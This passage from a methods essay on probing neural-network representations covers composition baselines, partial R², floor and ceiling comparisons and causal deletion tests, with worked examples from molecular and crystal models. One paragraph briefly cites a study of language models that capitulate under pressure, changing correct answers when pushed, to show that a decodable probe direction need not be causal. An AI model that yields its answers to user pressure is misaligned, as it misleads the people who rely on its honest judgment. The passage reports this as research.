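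Hewitt and colleagues used the method to revisit the two trained layers of ELMo, with its basic word vectors as the baseline. For coarse parts of speech, the baselined gains were 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, while the conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent difference between the layers therefore came from how well each kept information already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a later language model, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors also lasted into deeper layers than the baselined comparison suggested.

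These probes were linear, so a gain could mean that the representation makes existing information easier to use, rather than adding new information. In the z³ example, a linear model given only z scores 0 on (z − 1.5)², and adding x = z³ raises its score to 0.978. But z already determines the target, so a tree given z alone would score 1 and x would add nothing. Hewitt and colleagues intend their measure to depend on the family of probes, because they want to measure the information that a given family can use. Anyone looking for information beyond composition needs the strongest available composition model as a baseline.

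A weak composition model is the main danger with flexible probes too, since the activations may encode composition in a form that is easier to use than z. If the gain does not fall to about zero when the activations are shuffled among isomers, separately within the training and test sets, the composition model is too weak.

The joint model can also underestimate the gain, because it may overfit with 1,600 training molecules and hundreds of extra inputs. A small or negative gain is therefore weak evidence that the representation adds nothing.

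### Partial R²

Partial R² expresses the gain as a share of the variance that composition leaves unexplained:

partial R² = (R²(z and x) − R²(z)) / (1 − R²(z))

For linear regression, subtracting z from both the representation and the target gives the same quantity, because the regression gives x the same weights it would get if z were an extra input. Steier used this version as a robustness check. ViSNet scored 0.826 on the HOMO-LUMO gap, meaning its activations explained 83% of the variance that a linear regression on composition left unexplained. ANI-2x scored 0.691, SchNet 0.538 and MACE QM9 0.167.

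Multiplying these figures by 0.61, the share that composition leaves unexplained, puts them on the usual scale. ViSNet's figure becomes 0.50, close to its main ridge score of 0.513, but ANI-2x's becomes 0.42, well above its main ridge score of 0.331. This is probably because composition's contribution to the gap acts as noise when ridge fits 1,008 weights to 1,600 molecules, and subtracting it from the target removes that noise.

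The shortcut works only for linear models. Trees trained on two sets of residuals could still use nonlinear traces of composition in the activations to predict nonlinear effects of composition in the target. For trees, partial R² has to be computed from the scores of the two models in the formula.

### Composition and embeddings in 154,875 crystals

Stepurko and Laulainen give a large example of flexible probes that does not involve residuals. They passed 154,875 crystal structures through ORB-v3 and UMA-S, trained boosted trees on the resulting representations, and tested them on a held-out fifth of the crystals. They trained the same kind of trees, with the same settings, on 132 descriptors calculated from each crystal's formula. For ORB-v3, the table also includes ridge probes on the same activations:

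| Property | Composition, trees | ORB-v3, ridge | ORB-v3, trees | UMA-S, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy above hull (how far a crystal is from stability) | 0.296 | 0.906 | 0.948 | 0.960 |
| Band gap | 0.698 | 0.769 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Magnetic-moment density | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.839 |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.882 | 0.941 | 0.951 | 0.958 |
| Density | 0.888 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
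| Formation energy | 0.890 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The trees trained on representations and those trained on descriptors could both use composition information, so this comparison is not unfair to composition in the way that a tree score on a residual is. The nonlinear probe also showed gains that a linear one would have understated. For magnetic-moment density, ridge on ORB-v3 activations scored below the composition trees, while trees on the same activations scored above them.

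These are separate baselines, so the differences are baselined gains. For band gap, ORB-v3's gain is 0.890 − 0.698 = 0.192. In principle, a joint model would score at least 0.890, because it could ignore the descriptors, and it could score higher if they contained something useful that the representation had lost. The conditional gain should therefore be at least 0.192, if 0.698 is the best score possible from composition. On the same assumption, partial R² would be at least 0.192/0.302, or 64%, for ORB-v3 and 69% for UMA-S. When a representation scores below composition, separate baselines cannot show whether it adds anything.

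The assumption about composition is optimistic because a better-tuned model might score above 0.698, but it would have to score well above that to erase the gain.

Stepurko and Laulainen also tested networks with random weights. Band-gap scores fell by 0.27 to 0.30, to below the composition baseline, so the gain over that baseline depends on training. Density scores fell by no more than 0.06, and even an untrained network beat the composition baseline.

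### Floors and ceilings

A conditional gain also depends on how much gain was possible. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor, the best prediction from simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best prediction from everything the network receives. Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. When the data changed, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, mainly because the distance between floor and ceiling fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation still provided about 95% of the possible gain.

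If the ceiling is 1, this share equals partial R². A ceiling of 1 is reasonable to assume for the HOMO-LUMO gap, because the network's input fully determines it.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the probe to measure how much each feature shapes a representation. It predicts the activations from several groups of features, leaves out one group at a time, and measures how much more variance goes unexplained. This puts features on a common scale, unlike ordinary probe scores. In a speech model, probes identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but we can't tell from these figures which contributes more to the activations. For composition, though, a flexible probe might still recover a signal that explains only a small share of the variance, as the z³ residuals showed.

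### What the network uses

None of these scores shows that the network uses the information a probe finds. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an example in language models that give in under pressure. A probe direction that scored 0.632 was statistically significant, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour, and neither did removing one that scored 0.710. Removing a direction that scored 0.778 reduced the rate at which the model changed its answers by 4.8 percentage points.

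Testing whether a network uses information requires intervening on the network as it runs, as in the deletion experiments that Jiang examined. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) stresses that the deletion must be complete and leave unrelated information intact. Random subspaces of the same size again serve as the baseline.

### Choosing a measurement

The right measurement depends on whether the researcher wants to know about linear access, extra information or use:

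| Question | Measurement | Required checks |
|---|---|---|
| What can a linear predictor read after composition is gone? | Subtract composition, including squares and products, within each training fold. Train ridge with an intercept on the residual. | Confirm a score of about zero on average atomic mass and total mass. Test a target outside the subtraction, such as a cubic function of composition. Compare the result with the ceiling from a flexible composition model. |
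| Does the representation contain any information about the property beyond composition? | Train flexible models on composition alone and on composition plus activations. Report the gain and partial R². | Tune the composition model separately. Shuffle activations among isomers and confirm that the gain disappears. Repeat with an untrained network to see what training contributed. |
| Does the network use the information? | Remove or change the information inside the running network and measure the effect on its output. | Retrain several kinds of probe to look for anything left. Check that other information survived. Compare the effect with that of removing random directions. |
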